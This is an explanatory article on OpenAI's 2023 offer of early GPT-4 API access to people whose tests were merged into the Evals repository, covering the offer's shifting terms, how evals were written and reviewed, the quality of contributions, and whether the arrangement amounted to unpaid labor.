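# OpenAI's 2023 offer of GPT-4 access for contributions to its Evals repository

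## What OpenAI offered in March 2023

OpenAI Evals is a collection of tests for language models, together with the software that runs them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published it on 14 March 2023, the day it launched its GPT-4 model. Demand for GPT-4 exceeded what OpenAI could serve, and most developers who wanted to build on it had to join a waitlist. OpenAI offered earlier access to anyone who wrote a test that it accepted into the collection. The offer lost most of its value in July 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all its existing paying developers.

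The 2023 Evals framework is open-source software that anyone may download, run and change. OpenAI later used the same name for a hosted commercial testing platform, which was not part of the offer. It scheduled that platform to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### GPT-4 and the waitlist

GPT-4 is a large language model trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. It can answer questions, write code and follow instructions. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model's output still contained invented facts and reasoning errors, sometimes stated with great confidence.

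Members of the public could use GPT-4 through a subscription or through the API. The subscription, ChatGPT Plus, cost $20 a month, as Fortune (2023) reported on launch day. Subscribers could type questions to the model on the ChatGPT website, up to a usage cap. The API let a developer's own program send text to the model and receive an answer, so the developer could build GPT-4 into an app or run it over thousands of documents. OpenAI charged API customers $0.03 per thousand tokens of prompt and $0.06 per thousand tokens of answer. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. A request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer cost six cents.

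Paying for ChatGPT Plus did not include access to the API, which confused some customers. In *It looks like GPT-4-32k is rolling out*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a new subscriber could not find GPT-4 among the models available to their programs, and another user explained that ChatGPT Plus and the API were separate products. A developer on the same forum, fehzan (2023), joined the API waitlist on launch day and was still waiting on 25 March, despite being a Plus member and a paying user of the older GPT-3.5 model.

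OpenAI used a waitlist because its computing capacity was limited. It planned to invite some developers on the first day and then "scale up gradually to balance capacity with demand". Even Plus subscribers could expect limits, because OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained". According to Fortune, Stripe, Khan Academy and Duolingo were already partners and would integrate GPT-4 into their products.

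### What Evals was for

An eval tests a language model with a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. Each item, called a sample, contains a prompt and usually a reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct. One eval asks about walks on a flat plane. It is included in *tasks and metrics for Biomedicine from lmj*, a set of changes that Linmj-Judy proposed for another copy of the project. In the eval's simplest sample, the walker goes one mile south, one mile east, one mile north and one mile west, and the model has to calculate the area enclosed by the path. The reference answer is one square mile. To score a question like this, the software only has to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. When correct answers can take many forms, a language model can do the scoring instead, and the test is called a model-graded eval.

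OpenAI keeps the Evals framework on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change to them. The repository's front page is a text file called the README. Outsiders cannot change a repository directly, so they open a pull request, which is a proposal to add or change files. The maintainers may ask for corrections, reject the request or merge it, meaning accept it into the repository. Merged evals went into a part of the repository called the registry. To contribute an eval, a person had to write the samples, put them in the required format, open a pull request and get OpenAI's reviewers to merge it.

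Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, dates the creation of the Evals repository to 23 January 2023, seven weeks before the launch. That fits with OpenAI's statement that it already used Evals to guide the development of its models, by finding shortcomings and preventing regressions, in which a new version does worse than the old one at some task. Customers could use the framework to check whether a new version of a model still worked in their products. The payments company Stripe had used it, alongside human reviewers, to measure the accuracy of a documentation tool built on GPT.

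OpenAI also hoped that Evals would become "a vehicle to share and crowdsource benchmarks" (standard tests for comparing models), covering as many kinds of failure and difficult task as possible. As an example for contributors, it published an eval of ten logic puzzles, all of which GPT-4 failed. It supplied templates, so that in most cases contributors only had to add data. It also provided notebooks that showed how to run existing academic benchmarks in Evals.

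The ten puzzles indicated that OpenAI wanted questions its best model got wrong. People on the waitlist were supposed to find the failures of a model that they could not yet use in their programs. In *How do I get started doing evals?*, Sal asked other developers on the forum how anyone could evaluate the models without API access. Sal had joined the waitlist and hoped that an eval would bring priority.

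In the launch post, OpenAI invited everyone to test its models and "submit the most interesting examples", but offered nothing in return. It promised access in an email, in the README and in the form that contributors had to fill in, and the terms differed.

### Three versions of the offer

OpenAI emailed people who joined the waitlist, and two members of a robotics forum copied the email into the thread *How Long Is GPT4 Wait List?*. OpenAI wrote that it would send invitations gradually, starting with developers who had already built with its API. Contributors could "also gain priority access" if OpenAI merged their evals, "as this will help us improve the models for everyone". Priority meant a better place in the queue, but the email gave no date by which a contributor would get access.

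OpenAI went further in the README of an early version of *Evals*, writing, "For a limited time, we will be granting GPT-4 access" to people who contribute high-quality evals. It said it would ignore spam and poor submissions and, "due to high volume", would grant access only to the email address associated with an accepted eval. OpenAI did not mention a queue in the README, so on a plain reading, anyone whose eval it accepted would get GPT-4. It did not say when the offer would end.

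On 15 March, one day after the launch, TechBriefly's *You can improve GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* (2023) reported that OpenAI intended to give GPT-4 access to people who supplied "high-quality" benchmarks. The site had just complained that the work was all voluntary, "which is a huge bummer". Analytics India Magazine's *After Whisper, OpenAI Quietly Launches Evals* also described access as the incentive for contributors. Later that month, someone answered fehzan's question about the waitlist by pasting in the README, which included the offer, and wished the developer good luck.

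The third version was in the form that contributors completed when opening a pull request. A copy survives in hbVLMedia's pull request, which submitted mathematics and probability questions. The form refers to a rule that took effect on 10 April, so this version probably dates from around then. OpenAI now promised GPT-4 access only "to a limited number of contributors" among those whose submissions it accepted. Contributors also had to acknowledge that even if their pull request met every requirement, it might not be merged and they might not get access. OpenAI gave the high volume of submissions as the reason and wrote that it hoped "to set the right expectation".

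A merged eval earned a better place in the queue according to the email, access according to the README, and a chance of access according to the form. OpenAI kept the more generous paragraph in the README through several revisions, so the README and the form were in use together for a time. Someone who wrote an eval because of the README would have seen the narrower terms only when submitting it.

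OpenAI's practice could be more generous than the form. It merged hbVLMedia's eval on 7 June 2023, and the reviewer wrote that GPT-4 API access should appear in the contributor's account "in the next few days". This single case does not show that every contributor with a merged eval got the same.

OpenAI offered permission to become a paying GPT-4 customer earlier than others. None of the three texts mentions free use or credit towards the bill. Early access was valuable to a developer with a product to build, but it mattered little to someone who only wanted to try the model, since they could subscribe to ChatGPT Plus for a month.

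### Other routes and the 32,000-token version

Contributing an eval was one of several ways to get access to the standard version of GPT-4. Earlier API customers had priority without writing an eval, and OpenAI was inviting other people from the waitlist as capacity allowed. Researchers who studied AI alignment or the effects of AI on society could apply for subsidized access through a separate program. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and on 27 March a Microsoft moderator told drace (2023), in *How can I get access to ChatGPT 4*, that existing Azure OpenAI customers could apply for GPT-4 with a form.

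At launch, OpenAI gave only limited access to gpt-4-32k, a version of the model with a longer context length. A model's context length is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Standard GPT-4 had a context length of 8,192 tokens, while gpt-4-32k had 32,768, or about 50 pages, and cost twice as much per token. OpenAI warned that it would process requests for the two versions at different rates, and many developers who had the standard version found that they could not get the larger one. In *How to get access to gpt-4-32k?*, one developer explained that their team had approval for the 8K model but needed 32K for its work, and another user pointed them to the Evals repository.

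Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI later confirmed that advice in the forum thread *Gpt-4-32k => The model*. He wrote that there was no waitlist for the 32K version at the time and that "the only way to get access is via submitting an eval". He added that OpenAI would share more details when it began a broader release.

Kilpatrick's reply dates from the summer of 2023 and was not part of the launch terms. It follows a post whose author notes that OpenAI had released gpt-4-32k-0613 that day. Willison (2023), in *Running OpenAI's large context models using llm*, dates OpenAI's announcement of its new models to 13 June. Kilpatrick therefore wrote on 13 June at the earliest, three months after the launch.

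Before that, at least one person had got access to the 32K version without contributing an eval. A user in *It looks like GPT-4-32k is rolling out* credited joining the waitlist within hours of its opening and naming the longer context as the main attraction. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI stopped admitting people to the 32K version from the waitlist sometime in the spring. Kilpatrick's "only way" also left out Azure, where Microsoft was taking applications for gpt-4-32k as early as March.

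It is less clear whether an eval was enough to get access to the 32K version. Right after Kilpatrick's reply in *Gpt-4-32k => The model*, a contributor wrote that OpenAI had merged two of his evals "a little while ago" but that he still had no 32K access. He asked whether the offer covered both versions or only the standard one. In the README, OpenAI promised "GPT-4 access" without naming a version.

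### The opening of the API in July 2023

The offer depended on GPT-4 access being scarce, and OpenAI ended that scarcity on 6 July 2023. Both ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023) and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) confirm the date. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, every existing API developer "with a history of successful payments" could use GPT-4 with the 8K context from that day. OpenAI planned to admit new developers by the end of July and to raise usage limits afterwards, if it had the computing power. It also said that millions of developers had requested access since March.

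From then on, contributing an eval no longer helped developers who had already paid an API bill get access to standard GPT-4. OpenAI later stated that it had made GPT-4 available to all developers in July, but forum users who answered a developer named Paul described a slower process for new customers. They said that the waitlist was gone by the end of July, that new customers still had to wait for capacity, and that OpenAI had let in another group in mid-August. These users were describing what they had seen, but they were customers rather than OpenAI staff, so their account is weaker evidence than the announcement.

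The July opening did not cover the 32K version, so contributing an eval may have kept some value for developers who needed to process long documents. That advantage shrank later in 2023, when OpenAI launched a preview of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper model with a 128,000-token context window.

OpenAI removed the offer from the README without replacing the text around it. Two undated copies of the page are almost identical, but only one contains OpenAI's paragraph about GPT-4 access. OpenAI removed the paragraph before 15 December 2023, when EdmundKorley (2023), in *Merge branch 'openai:main' into main*, copied a rewritten README into a separate version of the repository. Neither the old text nor the new one contained the offer.

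About six months after OpenAI had opened GPT-4 to its paying customers, two contributors filled in a submission form that still contained the promise of access for a limited number of people and the notice that "right now, users do not have access". Their evals, one on Japanese prime ministers and the other on Icelandic grammar, are among the changes dated from 3 January 2024 onward in the history that Linmj-Judy reproduced.

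## How evals were written, reviewed and accepted

Contributors wrote an eval as two text files, one for the samples and one for the scoring settings, and most evals required no programming. Contributors tried the eval on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo model before submitting it, and OpenAI staff ran it on GPT-4 before deciding whether to merge it.

### The two files and the trial run

In OpenAI's *build eval*, a guide for contributors, the first step is to put the samples in a JSONL file, a text file with one record per line. Each record has a field called "input" for the prompt. In the simplest kinds of eval, it also has a field called "ideal" for the reference answer. Slightly simplified, one of the framework's ready-made samples is:

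`{"input": "The first US president was ", "ideal": "George Washington"}`

The contributor then registers the eval by writing a YAML file, a short list of settings that includes the eval's name and version, the location of the samples and the template that scores them. Anyone who changes the samples should also change the version, so that people who run the same version on the same model get similar scores.

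After that, one command runs the eval. A developer who tried this on 16 March 2023 kept a log in Japanese, *openai/evalにcontributeしてGPT-4のアクセス権をゲットする* ("Contributing to openai/eval to get access to GPT-4"). GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly answered three ready-made samples in a few seconds. The software stored old results, so the developer had to delete them after changing any samples for the score to update.

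Writing new samples took more effort. The developer thought two or three would be enough for his theme, but OpenAI's submission form required at least 100. He had ChatGPT write 100 short texts containing line breaks, then converted them to JSONL with a small program. OpenAI later recommended a similar shortcut in *Getting Started with OpenAI Evals* (2024), with GPT-4 writing both the questions and the reference answers. In OpenAI's demonstration, two of the five questions the model wrote were identical, so requiring 100 samples did not guarantee 100 different tests.

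### How the software scored answers

The usual score was accuracy, the share of samples the model answered correctly. The template determined which answers counted as correct.

Text-matching templates differ in how strict they are. The Match template accepts any answer that begins with the reference answer. In the Japanese log, one prompt was "OpenAI was founded in 20", the reference answer was "15", and the software accepted "15." with a full stop. The Includes template accepts an answer that contains the reference answer anywhere, so the model can work through the problem before answering. Text matching takes little computation and is consistent, but it can reject a correct answer because of its wording.

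Model-graded templates work in two steps. In OpenAI's example, a model first writes a joke. A second prompt tells a model to reason step by step about whether the joke is funny and finish with yes or no. The joke passes if the answer ends in "yes". OpenAI warned that the grading model would make mistakes. It advised people to check the model's decisions against human ones, and preferably to use a different model from the one under test. One eval in the registry used a model to grade 194 database queries without running them. Its description included a warning that the grading model might reject correct queries or accept faulty ones.

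OpenAI recommended that contributors of model-graded evals also supply human verdicts on their samples. The software could then report how often the grading model agreed with the humans. OpenAI wrote that this rate should be close to 1.0 in a good eval.

Contributors could at first propose their own scoring code. The README still linked to a guide on custom scoring in late March 2023, when someone pasted it into fehzan's forum thread. A later version, published while the GPT-4 offer was still open, included OpenAI's notice that it was "currently not accepting Evals with custom code". The restriction was in force by early June, when hbVLMedia's submission form contained a similar rule, and the notice was still in the README that Ecosyste.ms copied in May 2025. Contributors could still write new instructions for a model judge, but could not submit an eval that needed its own program to check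 the answers, for example by running a database query.

### The acceptance rules

Under the criteria in OpenAI's submission form, the samples in an eval had to share a theme and show a particular kind of failure, such as poor reasoning about the physical world. A human had to be able to do the task and a model had to be unable to, but OpenAI did not want tasks that were beyond language models altogether. Each eval needed clear right answers or, for some model-graded evals, an exhaustive set of grading criteria. From 10 April 2023 the minimum was 15 samples, down from 100 in mid-March, a change OpenAI hoped would make evals easier to write.

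The eval also had to "fail on GPT-4", and OpenAI would probably reject it if GPT-4 scored above 90%. Most contributors could not check this because they did not yet have API access to GPT-4. OpenAI told them to run GPT-3.5 Turbo instead and promised that they would soon be able to see GPT-4's scores. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could type a few samples into the website by hand, but testing a whole eval this way was slow.

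With only 15 samples, one answer could decide the outcome, so luck mattered a good deal. If GPT-4 got 14 right, its score was 93.3% and OpenAI would probably reject the eval. If it got 13 right, its score was 86.7% and the eval passed this test. If GPT-4 has a probability *p* of answering any question of a given kind correctly, its chance of getting at least 14 of 15 right is 15*p*¹⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁵. The table shows the result for three values of *p*, with the old minimum of 100 samples for comparison. These figures are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

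| GPT-4's true accuracy | Chance of scoring above 90% on 15 samples | Chance of scoring above 90% on 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 55% | 45% |
| 95% | 83% | 97% |

A 15-sample eval on which GPT-4's true accuracy was 80% had about a one-in-six chance of going over the 90% limit, and one on which its true accuracy was 95% had a similar chance of staying under it. This assumes that the samples are independent, but GPT-4 often gets questions on the same theme right or wrong together, which makes a short eval even less reliable. By lowering the minimum number of samples, OpenAI saved contributors work but made its 90% rule much less accurate.

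### Pull request 1112

hbVLMedia's pull request, number 1112, contained two evals, one on simple mathematics and one on logic and probability. The thread gives no submission date, but GitHub numbers pull requests in order, and ggendro opened number 1078 on 1 June 2023. hbVLMedia therefore submitted the evals between 1 June and 7 June, when OpenAI merged them.

The submission initially broke several rules. One eval had three samples and the other had five. hbVLMedia left the form's checkboxes empty and did not replace the placeholder text where the samples belonged. OpenAI had warned that it would close incomplete submissions, but one of its reviewers, usama-openai, asked for changes instead.

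The reviewer singled out one sample as ambiguous. In it, an ant crawls at one centimetre per second along a rubber rope that starts one kilometre long and stretches by another kilometre every second. The question was whether the ant would ever reach the end, which calls for a yes or a no, but the instructions were to answer with only a number, rounded to four decimal places. The reference answer was "8.9 10^43421".

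That number is the crossing time in years. After *t* seconds the rope is 1 + *t* kilometres long, so the ant covers 1/(100,000(1 + *t*)) of its length each second. The total fraction covered is ln(1 + *t*)/100,000, which reaches 1 after about *e*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or 8.9 × 10⁴³⁴²¹ years. hbVLMedia's solution was correct, but the question it answered was not in the sample. A model that answered "yes" or gave the time in seconds would have scored zero.

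The reviewer also asked hbVLMedia to let the model reason before answering and to have it put the final answer in square brackets, where the Includes template could find it. The original instructions told the model to "provide no explanation", and models do worse at arithmetic without intermediate steps, so a low score could have come from the prompt rather than from a lack of ability. After the changes, the reviewer approved the evals without posting GPT-4's score.

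ggendro's pull request had the opposite problem with size. It contained a text version of Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes. The same reviewer found 10,000 samples too many and set a limit of 2,000 per dataset. He also found settings that pointed to the wrong data or to an eval that did not exist.

The reviewer then noticed that a model could write out the correct pattern instead of the letter the software checked for. ggendro's first correction made the instructions more ambiguous, so the reviewer supplied a better sentence himself. OpenAI merged the pull request on 8 June, a week after ggendro opened it. The review caught faults in both cases that would have distorted the scores.

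A cybersecurity eval in the project history that Linmj-Judy copied was closer to what OpenAI had asked for. The model received a list of file locations from Windows computers and had to pick the one most likely to belong to malware. In one sample, the right choice was chrome.exe in a folder where Chrome does not normally install itself. The author built 93 tests from 32 malicious and 44 harmless locations, mixing one malicious location with 5, 10 or 20 harmless ones.

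GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 17 of the 93 tests (18.3%). Random guessing would score about 10% if the three list lengths were equally common. The author guessed from some manual tests in ChatGPT that GPT-4 might score around 80%, but added, "I'll need access to check". This eval had a clear theme, a task that experts could do and enough samples for a meaningful score. However, the 93 tests drew on only 32 malicious locations, so many must have shared a correct answer.

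### How many people took part

OpenAI received many submissions in the first days. By 16 March, two days after the launch, the Japanese log's author had opened pull request number 241, and OpenAI had merged only one new eval from an outside pull request. He did not expect OpenAI to merge his. GitHub numbers pull requests, bug reports and discussions in one sequence, so 241 is only an upper limit on the number of pull requests by then. Likewise, there had been at most 1,112 pull requests when hbVLMedia submitted number 1112, and probably far fewer evals.

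Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / evals issue stats* gives the most specific figures. It lists 273 pull requests by 165 people, of which OpenAI merged 108, or about 40%. That is not a reliable acceptance rate, because the list is almost certainly incomplete and includes 30 pull requests from people with a formal role in the project. The pull requests and 58 bug reports and other issues total 331 items, while GitHub's numbering had passed 1,100 by June 2023.

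By May 2025, 447 people had made 669 commits, or accepted changes to the repository, according to Ecosyste.ms. Star History, a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed 442 contributors on 22 November 2026. Both contributor counts include OpenAI staff and people who only fixed bugs or documentation, so the number of outsiders with a merged eval was probably in the hundreds but below 450. Contributors averaged 1.5 commits each, so most made very few.

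Star History also recorded 19,800 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) and 3,100 forks (personal copies). These numbers measure interest in the project, and anyone could add a star without writing an eval.

The evals in the registry are also hard to count. *Source Code Overview*, an automated analysis dated 4 May 2025, found 516 YAML files and 644 JSONL files in the main part of the repository. One YAML file can register several evals, as ggendro's did, while others contain only grading instructions or lists of evals. The JSONL figures cannot be used to count samples because they average exactly three lines per file, which is the length of the placeholders that GitHub keeps when it stores large files separately.

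The subjects in *Registry Info*, a partial list of registry files, include chess, chemical equations, Caesar ciphers, emotional intelligence, finance, and Belarusian and Bulgarian vocabulary.

Review times varied. In the forum thread that Sal started, one user described a backlog and expected a review to take a week or two. Some people with open submissions were already asking whether OpenAI still accepted evals. The two June reviews took a week or less, while in Ecosyste.ms' incomplete records, pull requests took about a month to close on average. The available records do not show how many evals people submitted, what share OpenAI accepted, or how many contributors received GPT-4 access.

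### Quality of the collection

A merged eval could still be a poor test. One eval, recorded in Linmj-Judy's copy of the history, asked models to continue famous Russian poems. Its author argued that knowing such poems would improve a model's multilingual ability and cultural knowledge. All five samples were lines by Pushkin, so the eval mainly tested whether the model had memorised well-known texts. One reference answer included the word "гнетом", which can also be spelled "гнётом". A model that recited the line perfectly but used the second spelling would fail a strict text match.

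Contributors were concerned about quality too. One proposed screening submissions with GPT-4 and wrote a prompt for critiquing samples against OpenAI's criteria. He tried it on an eval that asked who had written various lines of Tang dynasty poetry, and reported that GPT-4's critique seemed favorable. But one of the five samples had the wrong reference answer. It credited a famous line about spring blossom to 韩翊 (Han Yi) instead of 韩翃 (Han Hong), so a model that gave the correct name would have been marked wrong. The contributor acknowledged that he did not know how to verify reference answers, and thought that evals with wrong ones would probably have negative value.

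Someone in the same discussion guessed that OpenAI's reviewers might have only a small quota of GPT-4 accounts to give away, which would explain why they merged so few evals at a time, whatever the quality. The submission form gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI had reserved the right to merge an eval without granting access, so a shortage of accounts did not have to hold up merges.

The 90% rule made wrong reference answers more damaging. A wrong reference answer makes a correct response look like a failure, and OpenAI was looking for apparent failures. Suppose that 5% of samples have wrong reference answers, and that GPT-4 is always marked wrong on those and answers 80% of the rest correctly. Out of 1,000 samples, it would appear to fail 240, and 50 of those (21%) would be the contributor's errors. These percentages are invented, but any filter that selects for failures will have this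 effect.

Later benchmark projects required written solutions or second opinions, which OpenAI's 2023 submission form did not. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) also favoured hard questions, accepting those that at most three of five models answered correctly. Its contributors had to write out full solutions, which exposed several mistakes. They could also inspect one another's questions, and they rechecked any of their own that no model had solved. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes how OpenAI checked SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed.

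The rule also skewed the collection towards GPT-4's weaknesses. A model with different weaknesses could outscore GPT-4 on these evals without being better overall. The registry was therefore more useful for finding faults in GPT-4 than for ranking it against its competitors.

There is no known audit of the whole registry, so the share of faulty samples is unknown. Checking hundreds of contributed tests takes a lot of work, and maintaining them is difficult too. Inspect Evals, a later community collection, stopped accepting new eval code in May 2026 and began listing evals that their authors maintain elsewhere. Its *About the Register* explains that maintaining quality and compatibility in a single package was unsustainable.

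## Whether the offer was free labor

OpenAI did not pay for evals. It gave some successful contributors an earlier chance to become paying GPT-4 customers, and the other contributors received nothing. Early access was valuable in March 2023 to a developer with a product to build, but worth little by June. OpenAI benefited from learning where its model failed, though there is no public evidence that it trained a model on the tests.

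### What each side gave and got

Contributors mainly gave their time. The contributor who wanted to screen submissions with GPT-4 had submitted two evals, and he wrote that he had spent excessive time rechecking every answer.

Contributors also paid for their own trial runs. OpenAI told people in the README to be aware of the API costs, but these were small. GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $0.002 per thousand tokens at the time. If each sample used 200 tokens, an eval with 100 samples would have cost four cents to run, and the 10,000 samples that ggendro first submitted would have cost $4.

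Contributors also gave up control of their data. The submission agreement in hbVLMedia's pull request required them to release their samples and scoring logic under the open-source MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the material if they keep the copyright and licence notice. Contributors had to have the rights to whatever they uploaded. OpenAI also reserved the right to use the data in "future service improvements to our product". The MIT licence already allowed that, so the clause mostly served to inform contributors.

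The agreement applied to a contributor's "submission", not only to merged evals. On a plain reading, it gave OpenAI the same rights over evals it rejected, even though their contributors received nothing.

Contributors who got access paid the listed price for GPT-4. OpenAI spent staff time on reviews and gave up some scarce computing capacity, but it gained a paying customer each time it granted access.

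### The case against the offer

Few people seem to have criticised the offer as unpaid work in 2023. The clearest example is TechBriefly's complaint, the day after the launch, that the work was all voluntary. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, people objected to OpenAI's name and its secrecy about how it had built GPT-4, while one user included Evals in a summary of the launch without objecting to it. gHacks' *Everyone can aid in the improvement of GPT-4 with OpenAI Evals* presented the release as a way to fix problems faster. Complaints on OpenAI's forum were mostly about the wait for access.

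*Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations* (sarin and Bao, 2024) makes a broader argument about projects that ask the public to judge language models, such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The paper does not mention OpenAI Evals, so applying its argument to Evals is an inference.

One of sarin and Bao's two criticisms is that these projects accept only the kinds of feedback that companies can easily use to develop models. People can vote or give ratings, but they cannot deliberate with one another or challenge the system's purpose. This criticism only partly fits Evals. sarin and Bao name open source as a movement in which discussion is central, and Evals contributors discussed quality and argued over wording with reviewers. However, OpenAI alone decided what counted as a good test, and it stopped accepting custom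 code, which it had advertised as an option at launch.

Their other criticism fits OpenAI's offer better. They argue that companies appeal to the social good to get free work, while the people who do it are "excluded from the governance of what they help produce". OpenAI asked for evals partly on the grounds that they would improve its models for everyone. Contributors had no say in which failures OpenAI fixed or how it used the improved model.

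For sarin and Bao, crowdsourced evaluation becomes less exploitative only as contributors gain real power over how companies develop and use the models, so paying cash for every eval would not have been enough. They recognise a conflict between their two criticisms, because richer forms of participation take more time and so produce more unpaid work. They acknowledge that they could not say concretely how to make evaluations less exploitative.

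Their paper does not estimate how much value companies gain from contributions or explain how to distinguish exploitation from ordinary volunteering, such as reporting a bug in a company's free software. Without such a distinction, a great deal of activity that most participants find worthwhile would also count as exploitation.

The critics can make a stronger case from the details of the offer. Contributors, most of whom could not run GPT-4, had to finish the work before learning whether they would get anything for it. This resembles what economists call an all-pay contest, in which every entrant puts in the effort but only the winners get a prize. The organiser can also benefit from the losers' work, and in this case OpenAI obtained rights over it.

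### The case for the offer

Contributing was voluntary, and OpenAI was open about what it wanted. Its launch announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *GPT-4 is OpenAI’s most advanced system (and it's here...)*, listed the waitlist first and then mentioned "priority API access to those who contribute evals". Developers who disliked the offer could stay on the waitlist without contributing. The submission form also stated that access was not guaranteed.

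Contributors could benefit even if they did not receive GPT-4 access. Developers building on OpenAI's models had reason to want OpenAI to fix failures that affected their products, and they could keep using a test that OpenAI rejected. The software also supports private evals, so developers who wanted tests only for themselves did not have to share them.

The best argument that OpenAI did not simply take the work for itself is the MIT licence, which did not give the company exclusive control of the tests. A participant in the discussion about screening submissions praised OpenAI for letting anyone use the evals in their own project. Another developer suggested using the collection to compare openly available models, and cited OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, as an example of how to run Evals on models from other developers.

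These defences have limits. The terms were public, but the README promised more than the form did. Developers who needed the 32,000-token version also had less choice, because by June OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick was telling them in *Gpt-4-32k => The model* that an eval was the only way to get it. Anyone could download the tests, but OpenAI had selected them because they exposed GPT-4's failures, and only OpenAI could change GPT-4, so it was in the best position to benefit.

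### Whether early access counted as pay

OpenAI offered GPT-4 access as an incentive, and some developers wanted it enough to work for it. In that sense the access was a form of compensation, though an unusual one, because people who did no work could get the same access by waiting.

The value of access therefore depended on how much waiting it saved, which was hard to predict. One forum user worked for several companies that had joined the waitlist on the same day, and months later only half of them had access. A merged eval could have been worth a lot to a company still waiting, but much less to one of the others.

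The benefit of early access also depended on the merge date. An existing paying developer whose eval was merged on 7 June 2023, as hbVLMedia's was, could get access at most 29 days before the July opening, compared with up to 97 days for an eval merged on 31 March. In the forum thread that Paul started, another user indicated that an API bill of a dollar from before 6 July had been enough to qualify.

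A simple calculation shows how much access had to be worth to justify the work. Let *c* be the cost of writing the eval, *m* the chance that OpenAI merges it, *a* the chance of getting access after a merge, and *V* the value of getting access early. If access is the only benefit, contributing pays off on average when

*m* × *a* × *V* > *c*.

If an eval takes eight hours and the contributor values an hour at $50, *c* is $400. With a 40% chance of a merge, roughly the share in Ecosyste.ms' incomplete records, early access has to be worth more than $1,000 to justify the work if every merged eval brings access, and more than $2,000 if only half do. The hours, the wage and the chances of access are assumptions, but the result would not change much for a hobbyist. Few people would pay $1,000 to use a model a few weeks or months sooner, especially with ChatGPT Plus available. A start-up whose product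 depended on GPT-4 might have considered that cheap.

OpenAI received free labor from people whose evals it rejected, and from any whose evals it merged without granting access. But the term poorly describes an exchange in which a developer wrote a test over a weekend and got GPT-4 two months early.

### Whether OpenAI used the tests

OpenAI said from the beginning that it wanted to use the tests to improve its models. On launch day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by gHacks that OpenAI was releasing Evals "to allow anyone to help improve our models". OpenAI also wrote in the README that its staff "actively review these evals when considering improvements to upcoming models". It kept that sentence in a later README that no longer contained the offer of access.

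OpenAI's policy was to run submissions on GPT-4 before deciding whether to merge them, so its staff would at least have learned about some of the model's failures. There is no known public account of OpenAI changing a model because of a particular outsider's eval.

OpenAI was more specific about how it used the work of more than 50 experts it enlisted before the launch to try to make GPT-4 behave dangerously. In the launch post, OpenAI said their feedback and data contributed to its safety measures. For example, it said it had collected more data to improve the model's refusal of requests about making dangerous chemicals. OpenAI gave no similar example for Evals, but this is only weak evidence that it made little use of the tests, because companies do not report every use of outside feedback.

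Engineers can use an eval to guide development by looking for ways to fix the weakness behind a low score. Training on the eval would be a different use, because the model would learn from the samples themselves. The version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 could not have learned from evals written after its release, but later versions could have.

OpenAI had a reason not to train on the evals. Training on an eval makes it less useful, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. However, the files were on a public website, so any company that collected text from the web could have unintentionally included them in its training data.

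Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether OpenAI trained on the contributions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a transparency report from a Stanford University research centre, gave GPT-4 zero for disclosing the size of its training data, let alone its contents. OpenAI reserved the right to use contributions, but that is not evidence that it trained on them.

The charge of free labor does not depend on whether OpenAI trained on the contributed samples, because a list of a model's failures is valuable to its developer either way.

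### What similar work earned elsewhere

Academic projects have often rewarded contributors with credit. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests published in 2022, made its contributors co-authors of the resulting paper. Every Eval Ever, a 2026 project that collects evaluation results, also offers co-authorship. Co-authorship costs the organisers almost nothing and is worth little to a software company, but a researcher can list the paper for the rest of a career. Priority access to GPT-4, by contrast, lost most of its value within four months.

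The Inverse Scaling Prize offered cash for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Like OpenAI, its organisers were looking for failures. OpenAI used one of the winning tasks, hindsight neglect, in its GPT-4 launch post to show that the new model had reversed the trend.

OpenAI later paid for tests. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations, it recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience, who had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) says the experts "were well compensated for their time and experience" but gives no rates. OpenAI's recruitment page for future rounds, *Contribute to real-world knowledge work*, says a vendor is looking for the experts and does not mention pay.

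The GDPval paper gives an idea of what such work is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues valued each task by multiplying the time a professional would need by the median wage in that occupation. The average was $391, so all 1,320 tasks would be worth about $517,000. This is the estimated cost of doing the tasks, not what OpenAI paid people to create them, and it leaves out the human reviews, which averaged five per task.

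A paid programme that OpenAI ran in 2024 is closer to the Evals offer. At an online event that July, OpenAI (2024) described projects in which experts wrote new questions that "we expect GPT-4 will not be able to answer", for use in training or evaluating models. Natalie Cone, who led the community programme, called the pay "more than competitive in the industry". Her colleague Spencer Papay said OpenAI wanted the hardest possible questions to measure how much future models improved.

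OpenAI screened these experts for particular projects and gave them access to its researchers, whereas anyone could submit an eval in 2023. But much of what it bought from them was questions that GPT-4 got wrong, the same thing it had requested from volunteers 16 months earlier. The amount it paid is not public. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero on disclosing how it compensates the people who produce its data.

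## How the offer compares with other outside evaluation

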